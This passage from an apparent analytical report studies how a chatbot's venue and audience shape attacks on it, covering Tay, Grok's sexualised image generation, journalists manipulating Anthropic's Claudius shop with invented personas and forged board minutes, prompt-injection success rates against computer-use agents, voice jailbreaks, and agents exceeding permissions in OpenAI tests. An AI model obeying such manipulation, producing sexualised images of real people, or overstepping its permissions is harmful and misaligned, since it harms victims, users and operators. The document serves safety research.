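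The launch also harmed the owners of the character and the voice. Jones's family had allowed his voice to be used after his death in a product for "fans of all ages", and within hours strangers were using it to say slurs. Advertisers were at risk too. Game File describes a clip in which Vader, standing near an officially licensed Jeep, told a player that the Force was a far more potent ally than any Jeep Wrangler. No safety filter would block that remark, but a sponsor might object to it.

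Disney may have become more careful as a result. Dexerto's *Epic disputes Disney Fortnite slowdown after Darth Vader AI incident* summarises a Wall Street Journal article in which anonymous sources said the episode had made the company wary of AI tools and player-made content. Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney, called an anonymous quote in the article "BS" and said the two companies were working together about ten times faster than is usual in the industry. Sweeney answered the complaint about speed, but Disney could have approved Vader quickly and still regretted the launch.

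## One system in different venues

No one can tell from a single failed launch whether the venue, the model or bad luck was to blame. If a company runs the same system in two venues and it fails in only one, the model alone can't explain the difference, so the venue may be a cause. The case for the venue is weaker if other things changed too, and companies rarely move a chatbot without also changing its language, instructions, filters or model, any of which could explain the difference instead. Microsoft, xAI and Anthropic have each run closely related systems in more than one venue.

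### Microsoft's chatbots in three countries

By the time Tay failed on Twitter in March 2016, Microsoft had been running XiaoIce in China for nearly two years. The company counted about 40 million users, and Fortune (2016) reported that XiaoIce chatted with 15 million of them. Some users were almost certainly hostile. Even if only one in 10,000 of those 15 million were hostile, that would be 1,500 people, enough for a coordinated attack.

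XiaoIce and Tay each ran on both private and public platforms, so they can't be classed simply as a private chatbot and a public one. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) lists among XiaoIce's platforms the messaging apps WeChat and QQ, and Weibo, a public social network similar to Twitter. Microsoft released Tay on Snapchat, GroupMe and Kik as well as Twitter, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Gives Social AI Chatbots Another Try With Zo* (2016).

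Comparing Tay on Twitter with Tay on Kik would remove most differences other than venue. The messages that made the news came from Twitter. But only the user would have seen a racist reply on Kik, so outsiders can't tell whether Tay behaved better there or failed without the public noticing.

Comparing Tay with XiaoIce brings in several differences besides the venue:

| | XiaoIce in China | Tay in the United States |
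|---|---|---|
| Language | Chinese | English |
| Censorship | Strict state censorship of the internet | Only the rules of Microsoft and the platforms |
| Design | A companion for long relationships | An entertainer for 18- to 24-year-olds |
| Source of replies | At first, mainly stored replies | Partly what users wrote to it |
| Growth | From 2.9 million users to 20 million by its third version | Open to everyone on the first day |

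The source of a chatbot's replies may matter most. If Tay learned from the people who wrote to it, hostile users on Twitter could corrupt it much more easily than a chatbot that chose from stored replies. The venue would then be dangerous mainly for chatbots that learn from their users.

Censorship could have helped XiaoIce by limiting what the chatbot said and by making users afraid to publish forbidden answers. Lui (2016) reports in *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics* that XiaoIce gave evasive answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Microsoft confirmed the filtering but didn't say whether it covered politics. When asked about toppling the Communist Party, XiaoIce once replied, "Am I stupid? Once I answer you'd take a screengrab." A prankster can use screengrabs in this way to show a private chat to an audience.

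Microsoft also designed XiaoIce to suit the users it wanted. According to Zhou and colleagues, the company examined the conversations of millions of people and labelled each person "desired" or not, partly by whether they swore, bullied or made inappropriate requests. Most of the desired users were young women, so Microsoft made XiaoIce an affectionate 18-year-old girl. This might have reduced the share of hostile users. But a similar persona did not protect Lee Luda, and may have attracted some of the men who harassed it.

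XiaoIce had trouble with Chinese platforms too. Tencent, which owns WeChat and QQ, blocked it from WeChat within days of its launch in 2014. In March 2017 Tencent introduced a version on QQ, along with another company's chatbot, BabyQ. It removed both that summer after users shared remarks by the chatbots that appeared to criticise the government (BBC News' *Chinese chatbots shut down after anti-government posts*). XiaoIce had said that its "China dream is to go to America", according to screenshots described in *Uh Oh* (Darrow, 2017). BabyQ had said it was not a huge fan of the Communist Party, Taipei Times (2017) reported.

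An American company would not withdraw a chatbot for generating a message about wanting to visit America. What counts as a failure therefore depends on the venue, and XiaoIce's reputation as the better-behaved chatbot depends partly on judging it by American standards.

Microsoft's Japanese chatbot, Rinna, makes it harder to attribute the difference between XiaoIce and Tay entirely to Chinese censorship. Zhou and colleagues treat Rinna as XiaoIce under another name, running on the messaging app LINE. Japan has no comparable censorship, and Rinna had no scandal on Tay's scale. But Rinna's language and persona differed from those of both other chatbots, and the published measure of success is weak evidence of safety. Microsoft tried to maximise the average number of turns per conversation, which reached 23 across the whole system, but a long conversation in which a user coaxed a slur out of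 Rinna would also have raised that average.

Zo is the closest match for Tay because it was also an English-speaking chatbot for Americans, launched in the same year. Microsoft opened it in December 2016, by invitation, to people with Kik accounts. ITPro's *Microsoft reveals Zo chatbot as follow-up to Tay* describes this restriction as an attempt to prevent abuse. Zo still failed sometimes, as in 2017, when it told a BuzzFeed reporter that the Quran was "very violent", but Microsoft did not have to withdraw it within a day, and it lasted until 2019.

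Microsoft had changed the chatbot as well as the venue. Zo tended to shut down conversations about politics and religion, which would have stopped many of Tay's worst posts even on Twitter. Zo may also have been a different program from Tay, since Zhou and colleagues date XiaoIce's American launch to the version of August 2016, five months after Tay. Zo's record is therefore evidence for combining a private channel, an invitation list and a more cautious chatbot, but it does not show how much each contributed.

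### Grok on X and Grok elsewhere

Grok is a better test because one company offered it in several venues at once. Torkin Manes, a Canadian law firm, lists three of them: the public @Grok account, a private Grok feature inside X, and a separate app. Grok also has a website, Grok.com. When public replies filled with images of undressed women in January 2026, X restricted some of these venues but not others.

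xAI began by limiting Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers. The separate Grok app still made images for free, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). AI Forensics found that verified users accounted for 22% of image generations on X before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users kept making requests at the same rate and few others subscribed, the limit would have cut the number of images by about 78% without making the remaining requests less harmful.

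A few days later, X stopped the public account from putting real people in revealing clothing. It also blocked such images in countries where they were illegal. X's announcement, as reproduced by techyes, applied the country block to the Grok account and to "Grok in X". The separate app could still generate explicit images, according to PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*.

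Nine Reuters reporters then gave the chatbot photographs of themselves and one another and asked it to put the person in sexual or humiliating poses. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. In 31 of the 45 mid-January cases where it complied, the reporters had told it that the person was particularly vulnerable. The drop between the two rounds could be due to chance. By then the public account was no longer producing as many of these images, so the company's chatbot was behaving very differently depending on where people used it.

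xAI had deliberately created this difference by putting stronger safeguards on the public account than on the private chatbot, so the comparison can't show the effect of the venue alone. A private venue doesn't have to be permissive. When the reporters tried almost identical requests on ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, all three refused every time.

It is harder to establish whether harm fell or just moved from X to the Grok app and website. Both were already producing explicit images before X imposed any limits. AI Forensics dates Grok's adult "Spicy Mode" to August 2025, and it reported with Wired on explicit material from Grok.com two days before the date it gives for the subscriber limit. So the explicit images that journalists found on the app and website after the limits don't show that users had moved from X. Answering the question would require counts of the app's images before and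 after the change, and xAI holds those data.

Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that this kind of demand moves between venues. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined 4chan, an anonymous forum, around the time in 2025 when the US Congress passed the Take It Down Act, a law against sharing intimate images without consent. It compared the forum's "Adult Requests" board with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other boards that estimates what would have happened otherwise. The board received about 3,300 more posts than estimated, and 86% of sampled posts asked for fake sexual images of real people.

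The statistical evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.1). People who go to 4chan for such pictures are also probably more determined than those who joined a craze on X, many of whom may simply have stopped.

Some images also reappeared in public. In April 2026, NBC News found dozens of AI-generated sexual images and videos of real people that users had posted on X over the previous month. That is far fewer than during January's surge, although a journalist's search is not a full count.

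Public humiliation on X seems to have fallen sharply, while people kept making images privately. Private images spare the victim public humiliation, but they may be more explicit, and she can't report an image she doesn't know exists.

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found that the companies had launched the image tool without proper safeguards and recommended suspending it on both X and the separate product until xAI could show that its safeguards worked (BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*). The commissioner evidently thought that restricting one venue was not enough. X rejected the findings, saying it had taken all reasonable steps.

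Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), Virginia alleges that X misled people in January about its restrictions, because users could still make the same images through the app and website. It also alleges that the subscriber limit "simply made that generation profitable". The developer, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics and that it reports offenders to the police.

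### A shopkeeper among colleagues and journalists

In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claude, under the name Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. The customers were Anthropic staff, who talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the company later replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, gave Claudius better tools, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The company also added a second agent as chief executive, after which discounts fell by about 80%. Weeks with a loss became rare after these changes.

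Anthropic says the improvement came partly because staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals and its internal red teaming had slowed as the novelty wore off. In the exposure formula, this is a drop in the number of attempts per hostile user. A developer looking only at the shop's accounts could easily have mistaken it for a more robust system. Anthropic noticed the drop and took the shop to a newsroom.

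Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal told the story in an article that To Vima republished. Her newsroom started in mid-November with the older model, Sonnet 3.7. The newsroom's prompt also used nearly the same words as the original office prompt, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*. The office prompt told Claudius to make profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers.

Claudius followed its rules when only a handful of journalists were in the Slack channel. Then Stern opened the channel to nearly 70. After more than 140 messages, one reporter persuaded Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a day of free goods. Another invented a company rule that required it to stop charging. Claudius bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave both away, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

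This is the cleanest of the three comparisons because the audience grew while the model and platform stayed the same, although time also passed. Anthropic and its partner, Andon Labs, suspect that Claudius lost track of its goals as its context window, the text a model can process at once, filled with conversation. Seventy people in a shared channel fill it faster than five do. A larger audience can therefore increase both the number of attempts and the chance that each one succeeds.

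A larger group is also more likely to include someone very persistent. If one journalist in 30 would send 140 messages to a vending machine for fun, a group of five has about a 16% chance of including at least one such person, and a group of 70 has a 91% chance.

After a week, Anthropic switched the newsroom system to Sonnet 4.5 and the chief-executive agent. This worked for a while, until the same reporter produced forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended the chief executive's authority. Both agents accepted the minutes, and everything was free again. The comparable system in Anthropic's offices had been making money.

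The journalists would be harder for the system to handle than Anthropic's staff, for several reasons. The exercise was new to them, their employer was going to publish the result, and by the second week they had practised on the older version. Anthropic had also invited them to test the system, so they had no reason to hold back. They weren't anonymous, which suggests that people will attack a chatbot under their own names when their colleagues find it funny. According to Anthropic, the model also had fewer guardrails than its public models, so the newsroom's success rate is a poor guide to ordinary Claude products.

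### Narrowing the audience

Companies narrow an audience mainly by invitation, age or country. An invitation list reduces the number of users and stops anyone who is banned from immediately returning under a new name. It is less certain whether it also reduces the proportion of hostile users. Many of the people who signed up to try Tay's successor may have wanted to repeat what happened to Tay. Anthropic's staff were about as trustworthy as an audience can be, and they still spent months trying to cheat the shop.

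Age limits protect vulnerable users more than they deter hostile ones. In October 2025 Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it limited their chat to two hours a day. They kept access to other features, such as making stories. The company barred minors from long private conversations instead of trying to make those conversations safe for them. Meta did the same with its own characters a few months later.

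Age checks make mistakes, and a teenager who lied about their age may stay in the adult version, with fewer protections. A sudden ban may also distress teenagers who have grown attached to a character, which is a good reason to phase it in. An age limit would have done little to protect Tay or Grok, because their attackers could easily have been adults.

Releasing a system country by country makes sense when languages, laws or moderators' local knowledge differ. Microsoft took XiaoIce from China to Japan, then to the United States, and by 2017 to India and Indonesia, adapting the persona to each region. Blocking a feature by country protects much less against harm that crosses borders. X blocked requests based on the user's location, so a woman in a country with a strict law was not protected from a man editing her picture in a country without one.

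### Learning in public

In his apology for Tay, Microsoft's Peter Lee argued that developers must improve AI with many people and often in public forums, because they can't predict every misuse without learning from mistakes. Tay's history supports much of this argument. Microsoft had tested Tay and had two years of experience with XiaoIce, but neither prepared it for Twitter. Anthropic likewise says that simulations are of limited use in forecasting how an agent will behave in the real world, and its own staff had stopped finding new faults.

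Open venues also let outsiders check a company's work. AI Forensics could measure how Grok's public images changed after the restrictions, but nobody outside xAI could take an equivalent random sample of what people made privately in the app.

But a developer can learn from hostile strangers without opening a system to everyone. About 70 journalists found weaknesses in Claudius within a few days, at a cost of roughly $1,000. Anthropic chose them because they were outsiders with strong reasons to misbehave, and it limited the damage they could do. The choice of testers can matter more than their number. Scatter Lab's six-month pilot of Luda had far more testers but left the company unprepared for the forums.

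Who bears the harm from a mistake also matters, because "we have to learn from mistakes" is a much better argument when the developer bears most of it. When Claudius gave away a games console, the people who lost money had agreed to the experiment. The women whose photographs Grok altered had not agreed to anything, and xAI learned little from their distress that child-safety groups hadn't told it months earlier.

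Developers learn the most from a staged release when it keeps the same channel and kind of user as the full release and limits only the number of users. For Tay, a trial with a few thousand ordinary Twitter users would have been better evidence of how it would behave on Twitter than XiaoIce's chats with millions of people in Chinese. The developer could then admit ten times as many users whenever failures stayed below an agreed limit.

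Small releases can't fully reproduce the conditions of a public one. Copying among users, publicity and jokes about the day's news all increase with the audience, so a developer that wants a public chatbot will learn some things only after public release. By then it should have found the failures that a few dozen determined people can produce in a week. It also has to be willing to halt the rollout if testing exposes serious faults. Snap opened My AI to everyone only weeks after outside testers had exposed its faults.

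## Usage data and experiments on hostile users

The exposure formula uses the share of hostile users, but nobody seems to have measured that share the same way in two venues. Researchers have counted toxic messages, insults and attempts to get past a refusal, usually in one venue at a time.

### Toxic messages in private chats

The two best-known public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, date from 2023 and 2024 and involve long-outdated models. WildChat gave people free access to OpenAI's models through a web page if they agreed to share their conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes mostly from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. Both contain private, one-to-one conversations, and Migliarini and colleagues list more than 200,000 users for each.

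In *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues found that 10.5% of users' messages were flagged as toxic by at least one of two automatic classifiers. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues reported that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 5% of conversations. The two figures aren't comparable, so Zhao and colleagues also applied OpenAI's tool alone to users' messages in both collections. It flagged 6.1% in WildChat and 3.1% in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

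The remaining gap probably comes from the users. Zhao and colleagues suggest that anonymity attracted people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a site that required registration. But Chatbot Arena didn't require an account either, so people's reasons for visiting may matter more. Someone who comes to compare models has less reason to request an explicit story than someone who has just found free access to a good model.

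The classifiers would flag a user who asks for an explicit story for private enjoyment, though that request isn't necessarily hostile. They would probably miss a user who politely pretends to be a chemistry teacher to get dangerous information.

Comparing these private chats with public ones is even harder. The Detoxify classifier flagged 3.9% of the chatbot's messages in WildChat and 0.09% of Grok's replies in Migliarini and colleagues' study. However, Zhao and colleagues counted any score above 0.1 as toxic, while Migliarini and colleagues required at least 0.9 for most categories. Because the thresholds differ so much, the gap doesn't show that the public chatbot behaved better.

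### BlenderBot 3

Meta released its research chatbot BlenderBot 3 to American adults in August 2022, as Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe in *BlenderBot 3*. The chatbot's web page was public, but each conversation was private. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months, all from users who had agreed to let Meta release their conversations.

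Xu and colleagues report that about 30% of participants were adversarial or sent toxic messages, and that this group accounted for 26% of conversations and 29% of users' messages. A conversation went into the group if Meta's safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. The average conversation had 23 messages, so two flagged messages were usually enough, and one was enough in a conversation of fewer than 20. A user who swore twice at the chatbot in frustration could therefore count the same as one who spent an hour trying to make it produce a slur. Xu and colleagues call the split "relatively arbitrary".

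The split reflected a real difference in behaviour. Paid raters judged 23% of users' messages inappropriate in the adversarial conversations, compared with 4.8% in the others. The chatbot's messages were inappropriate 2.4% of the time in adversarial conversations and 0.6% elsewhere. Given the number of messages in each group, the adversarial conversations produced about 62% of the chatbot's inappropriate messages. If Meta had kept out every hostile user, more than a third of the failures would have remained. A better model would fail less often with ordinary users, so the proportion today could be quite different.

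Users reported few of these failures. Raters judged 1.1% of the chatbot's messages inappropriate, but users marked only 0.1% that way, and raters thought nearly half of those were fine. Reporting was especially poor in the adversarial conversations, where users had little reason to complain about offensive replies they had worked to get. They marked about 0.1% of the messages there, although 2.4% were inappropriate.

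### Separating trolls from helpers

Meta planned to train later versions of BlenderBot on large batches of users' messages, which left time to remove bad data first. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to remove it in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. In a sample of real conversations, raters judged 31% of users' messages to be poor, and 42% of those (about 13% of all users' messages) were rude or inappropriate.

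The main experiment used simulated users who labelled messages as safe or unsafe. Half were helpers, who always gave the right label, and half were trolls, who gave the wrong one 80% of the time. A classifier trained on all the users' labels misclassified 31% of new messages, compared with 4% when all the users were helpers.

The best method first trained a classifier on part of the data and used it to predict the labels in the rest. It then discarded every user who disagreed with the predictions too often, along with any other labels that looked wrong. This cut the error rate to 12%, compared with 19% when the method judged each label separately. A single odd label may be an honest mistake, but a user with eight odd labels out of ten is probably a troll. When the trolls submitted only subtly abusive messages and labelled them all safe, however, filtering raised the error rate from 21% to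 28%.

Judging people by their past behaviour works only if a developer can recognise them when they return. This is easier in a messaging app that requires a phone number than on most social networks. The defence may therefore work less well in public venues, although Ju and colleagues did not test it there.

### Public exchanges with Grok

The rate of open hostility towards Grok on X looks very low. Bobek and colleagues classified 0.4% of requests in the spring of 2025 as harassment, compared with 9.9% as humour and 12.5% as debate. Their harassment category covers insults to Grok and requests to mock somebody, such as by making the person in a photograph bald and obese. It does not cover attempts to make Grok break its rules, which could fall under humour, image generation or almost any other category. A language model assigned the categories, and because harassment was so rare, a small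 error rate could change its measured share severalfold.

Mei and colleagues studied 41,735 exchanges from later that year and report that Grok acted as an "Adversary" in 12.2% of them, meaning only that Grok and a user disagreed, often because the user thought Grok was biased or out of date. They also found that 7.9% of exchanges included criticism of Grok's behaviour. Neither figure measures how often users attacked Grok, because disagreeing with a chatbot or criticising it isn't in itself an attack.

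Migliarini and colleagues describe trolling, in which users try to provoke or mislead Grok for show. Grok usually deflects this with a joke. For example, when one user wanted to see an AI go on a three-day bender and another asked whether it could drink, Grok answered that it had no body but could simulate a hangover. In the toxic replies they read, the researchers found no case where Grok obeyed a direct request for something like bomb-making instructions.

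All three studies started from Grok's replies and worked back to the requests, so they missed the more than one third of requests that Grok did not answer. If hostile requests go unanswered more often than others, the true hostile share is higher than in these samples.

Sampling also makes it hard to tell how often each person tries. Bobek and colleagues report that 76.8% of users called on Grok only once, but they had only a sample of its replies, so a person who made 20 requests could easily appear once. In Mei and colleagues' data, one account appears 123 times. They collected roughly one in 460 of Grok's English replies, so unless the sampling happened to catch a burst, that account may have made about 600 requests a day for three months, which seems more likely to be the work of a program than a person. Nothing shows that the account was hostile, but the most active accounts can make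 far more attempts than the average.

People on X may also be less hostile towards a chatbot than towards one another. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people made themselves with 50 that they made by calling on Grok. Within a day, 72% of the corrections people made themselves had drawn at least one personal attack, and none of those made through Grok had. The difference is too large to be due to chance. However, people chose whether to involve Grok, and those who did may have been calmer or joined milder disputes.

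### A survey of chatbot users

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports survey answers from 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week, out of 3,270 screened in the summer of 2024. About 28% of those who answered the question said they had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had deliberately refused, half of them more than once. Most respondents had never had a request refused. Of the 351 who had, roughly two in three tried to get around the refusal.

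That doesn't mean 28% of a new chatbot's users would attack it. The question covered anything a person had ever done, whereas the exposure formula concerns a fixed period such as a month. The 28% also includes people with innocent reasons, such as one who was writing a book with a gory scene and another who said the chatbot had misunderstood. Men were about twice as likely as women to have tried, but Grosse and Ebert found no trait that reliably predicted who would, so a developer probably can't keep these people out by selecting users by age or sex.

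In their survey, Grosse and Ebert asked separately about work and leisure for uploading files and sharing private data, and found that people were more careful with sensitive information at work. They give only one figure for jailbreaking, so the survey doesn't show whether it differs between the two settings.

| Where | What researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, private | Users' messages flagged by either classifier | 10.5% |
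| LMSYS-Chat-1M, private | Conversations flagged by one classifier | About 5% |
| BlenderBot 3, private | Conversations with over 5% of messages flagged | 26% |
| British weekly users, mostly of ChatGPT | People who had ever tried to get past a refusal | 28% |
| Grok on X, public | Requests classed as harassment | 0.4% |

The rates of hostility in the table are higher in private than in public, the opposite of the invented figures for Ladle. The difference may be partly real, since people will type things to a machine that they wouldn't post in front of their followers. But the definitions differ so much that applying one definition to all five could easily reverse the ranking.

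### Why people do it

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed dozens of people who attack language models. Their main motives were curiosity and fun, and some also worried about harm the models might do. The interviewees wanted to find a model's limits, generally meant no harm, and relied heavily on others' discoveries. People who agree to be interviewed about attacking chatbots are probably better-natured than those who don't, so the study provides little evidence about fraudsters or stalkers.

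Grosse and Ebert's respondents were more ordinary users, and their motives were more mixed. Roughly equal numbers wanted to be entertained, to test the chatbot's limits, or to get information it had refused to give. Unlike a prankster, someone who wants dangerous information doesn't need an audience and would probably rather ask in private. Making a chatbot private could therefore remove most of the attacks while leaving the most serious ones.

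Users also verbally abuse chatbots when they have no audience. In *I Hate You! Disinhibition with Virtual Partners* (2008), De Angeli and Brahnam studied conversations between lone users and Jabberwacky, an early web chatbot that could barely follow a conversation. About 10% of the distinct words in these conversations were abusive, and about 11% of the sample concerned hard-core sex.

A more humanlike chatbot may attract more abuse. Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel (2021), in *What's to Bullying a Bot?*, examined 283 conversations with another web chatbot, Cleverbot. Users were more aggressive and made more sexual comments when it behaved more like a person. The researchers warn that this was not an experiment, so the abuse might have had another cause. Still, the finding fits what happened to Lee Luda, and it suggests that some differences between venues come from the personas that companies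 give their chatbots.

Professional testers tend not to study these differences. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use collections of hostile prompts for testing models, and concluded that the way these practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook the context, the type of interaction and the particular user. Testing a model on a fixed list of hostile prompts can show how it responds to each one, but not how many people in a given venue will send something similar.

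### Mood, bad examples and anonymity

The best-known experiment on trolling concerns comments on a news article, not chatbots. In *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (2017), Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues recruited 667 people online and gave them a short quiz. Half got an easy version, and half got a very hard one that put them in a worse mood. Everyone then read an article and joined the discussion below it, which began with either three trolling comments or three harmless ones.

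Of the people who had the easy quiz and saw harmless comments, 35% wrote a post that raters judged to be trolling. The hard quiz or the bad example comments alone raised the share to just under half, and both together raised it to 68%. The 35% baseline is high because the definition of trolling was broad and included swearing and name-calling, so the increases matter more than the levels.

Cheng and colleagues also looked at real discussions on CNN's website, where one in four posts that readers had flagged as abusive came from somebody with no earlier record of abuse. The share of users who are hostile evidently depends on more than whom a company admits. A public thread can raise it by showing newcomers what others have got away with, as the replies full of images of undressed women did on X.

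Anonymity may contribute less to hostility than developers often assume. Lapidot-Lefler and Barak (2012), in *Effects of Anonymity, Invisibility, and Lack of Eye-Contact on Toxic Online Disinhibition*, had 142 people discuss a dilemma in pairs by online chat. They separately varied whether the partners knew each other's identity, could see each other, and had eye contact. Lack of eye contact increased hostility the most. This is consistent with the case of the Wall Street Journal reporters, who bankrupted a vending machine under their own names. The finding is less useful to developers, because a chatbot can't make eye contact with users in any venue.

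Both experiments measured how people treat other people. Applying their findings to chatbots is reasonable but untested, and Caramancion's result hints that people may react differently when a machine is involved.

### The same agents on three platforms

*Invisible Ink Threats* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of platforms. It tested seven AI agents that operate a computer for a user by clicking, typing and installing software. Each agent had an ordinary task, such as installing a program with help from a forum thread. The attacks were prompt injections containing instructions that looked harmless, such as to download an extra package or post the contents of a file.

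| Platform | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks tried | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum modelled on Reddit | 472 | 1,092 | 43.2% |
| File service (OwnCloud) | 668 | 1,008 | 66.3% |
| Chat app (RocketChat) | 701 | 1,008 | 69.5% |

An attack counted as successful if the agent tried to carry out the instruction, even if it failed to finish. Every test began with the agent looking at the planted text, so the differences don't reflect how easily it found the text.

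Zhang and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that the Reddit-like page surrounded the attacker's post with other threads, comments and buttons, which made the agent less likely to act on it, while the other two platforms displayed the post more prominently. The second is that in the chat app, a language model played an expert who delivered the instruction over several messages, and agents may be inclined to trust someone who seems knowledgeable.

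The evidence for the first cause is suggestive. The 23-percentage-point gap between the forum and the file service is far too large to be chance, but the tasks also differed, because Zhang and colleagues designed them to suit each platform. The forum tests also included more attacks of the least successful type, although not enough to explain much of the gap. A cleaner test would show the same post on the same forum, once on a crowded page and once alone.

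The second cause has much weaker support. The chat app's rate was only three percentage points above the file service's, which could easily be chance. The pattern also differed across models. The published rates imply that MiniMax-M3 followed the attacker 68% of the time in the file service, 53% on the forum and only 39% in the chat app, so the conversation seems to have been a warning sign for that model.

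The user's request mattered about as much as the platform. When users spelled out the steps to follow instead of just stating a goal, the average attack success rate fell by between 15 and 30 points for every agent. In a smaller test with four of the agents, Zhang and colleagues let the agent ask a simulated novice for permission. The novice approved most of the suspicious actions, and attack success rates rose in every case they tried, doubling from 21% to 42% for GPT-5.1 on the forum. Three real people without expertise approved about as often. An open venue full of beginners may therefore be more dangerous for an agent's users than a closed one for engineers, even with identical safeguards.

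These results concern p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and not how many attackers a forum or a chat app would attract. A public forum could easily have ten times as many people planting instructions as a company's internal chat, and that difference would far outweigh the forum's lower success rate.

### Voice and group chats

Most research on voice has been about whether models are easier to fool when people speak to them. In *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* (2024), Shen, Wu and colleagues found that jailbreaks written for text mostly failed when played aloud to the model. When they presented the requests as part of a story, the average success rate rose from 3% to 78%. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the result still matters because a developer that tested a voice product only with its existing text attacks would have wrongly concluded that the product was safe.

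Voice's effect on users is less clear. Schroeder, Kardas and Epley (2017), in *The Humanizing Voice*, found that people who heard someone explain a political view they disagreed with judged that person more thoughtful than people who read the same words did. If the effect carries over to chatbots, voice might make users kinder. But Keijsers and colleagues found that users were more abusive towards a more human Cleverbot, which suggests the opposite, because a spoken chatbot seems more human. No well-designed experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to speak or type to the same chatbot and then counted their attacks.

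There is even less evidence on group chats. The closest case is the newsroom vending machine, but nobody ran a second machine with a small audience over the same days for comparison. We also can't use this case to separate the effect of having more people from the effect of letting them watch one another.

### The experiment nobody has published

No published experiment has varied only the venue while counting attacks on a chatbot. Such an experiment would not be hard to run, since large platforms routinely run randomised tests on ordinary features. Ladle's developer could randomly give new users either public or private replies, keep the model, prompt and filters the same, and count how many users in each group try to make the chatbot misbehave. If the true shares were 3% in public and 1% in private, about 800 users in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

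Assigning individual users to public or private replies would underestimate the effect of copying, because users with private replies could still read the public ones and pick up tricks from them. The developer could avoid this by assigning each community, such as a Discord server, to one kind of reply. That would take many more users, because members of one server tend to behave alike. The developer would also have to decide in advance how much abuse in the public group would end the experiment, since some of the people harmed might never have agreed to take part.

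## What developers' own documents show about venue

Without such an experiment, a developer has to judge a new venue partly by guesswork, but it can still test its product there and write down what it expects. OpenAI conducted such tests in September 2026 for "dots", always-on agents that run on its GPT-6 Astra model and communicate with users through ChatGPT, text message, email and Slack. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results in an appendix.

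The main worry was prompt injection, since a dot keeps reading new emails while it works. OpenAI built simulated inboxes that each received 500 emails, including 166 attacks written by another AI model to make the dot reveal private information, forward mail or redirect payments. None of the 16,600 attacks across 100 runs succeeded. In a second test, the attacking model kept rewriting an email in response to how the dot behaved, and all 2,638 attempts failed.

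None of the 16,600 attempts succeeded, which puts the true success rate below about 1 in 5,500 by the usual rule of thumb for such tests. The real limit is looser, because the attacks all came from one attacking model and landed in only 100 inboxes. The result is strong, but it is still compatible with about 180 successful attacks a month if a million users each receive one such email a month. The appendix doesn't estimate how many hostile emails a real dot will receive. A third of the test emails were hostile, which makes sense for a stress test but can't be used to estimate the share in real inboxes.

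Testing the product also revealed a problem that testing single requests would have missed. Dots sometimes went beyond what the user wanted when OpenAI gave them a series of tasks with changing permissions, for instance by carrying information from one task into another. Increasing the number of tasks in the middle of the series from five to ten raised the rate of these moderate violations from 8.6% to 19.7%.

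Human testers posed as coworkers and marketplace websites, and OpenAI tightened the rules on when a dot must ask for permission. OpenAI launched dots with some known weaknesses, reasoning that the attacks needed a lot of setup and were often hard to reproduce. This reasoning covers how hard each attack is, but not how many people will try. The appendix also doesn't give separate results for attacks through Slack or text messages.

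OpenAI acknowledges that results from one setting may not carry over to another. It had GPT-6 Sol, a smaller model, redo 50,319 internal coding tasks and counted 42 seriously misaligned actions, compared with 66 for the previous model. It cautioned that these results were better evidence about internal use than about public use, because internal users and the public use the model differently.

### The five tests, company by company

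Most large developers also publish general rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. These include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. The table uses the 2025 versions, but companies revise these rules often, so newer versions may do better. Microsoft's Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template, from 2022, is a form for product teams to fill in.

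| Company and document | Names the venue | Estimates hostile use there | Can change or stop a launch | Outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, appendix on dots | Channels, but hardly the audience | No | Yes, through an internal report | A summary |
| Anthropic, scaling policy | No | No | Yes, mainly on capability | Summaries |
| Google, safety framework | Only in separate model cards | No | Yes, on capability | Summaries |
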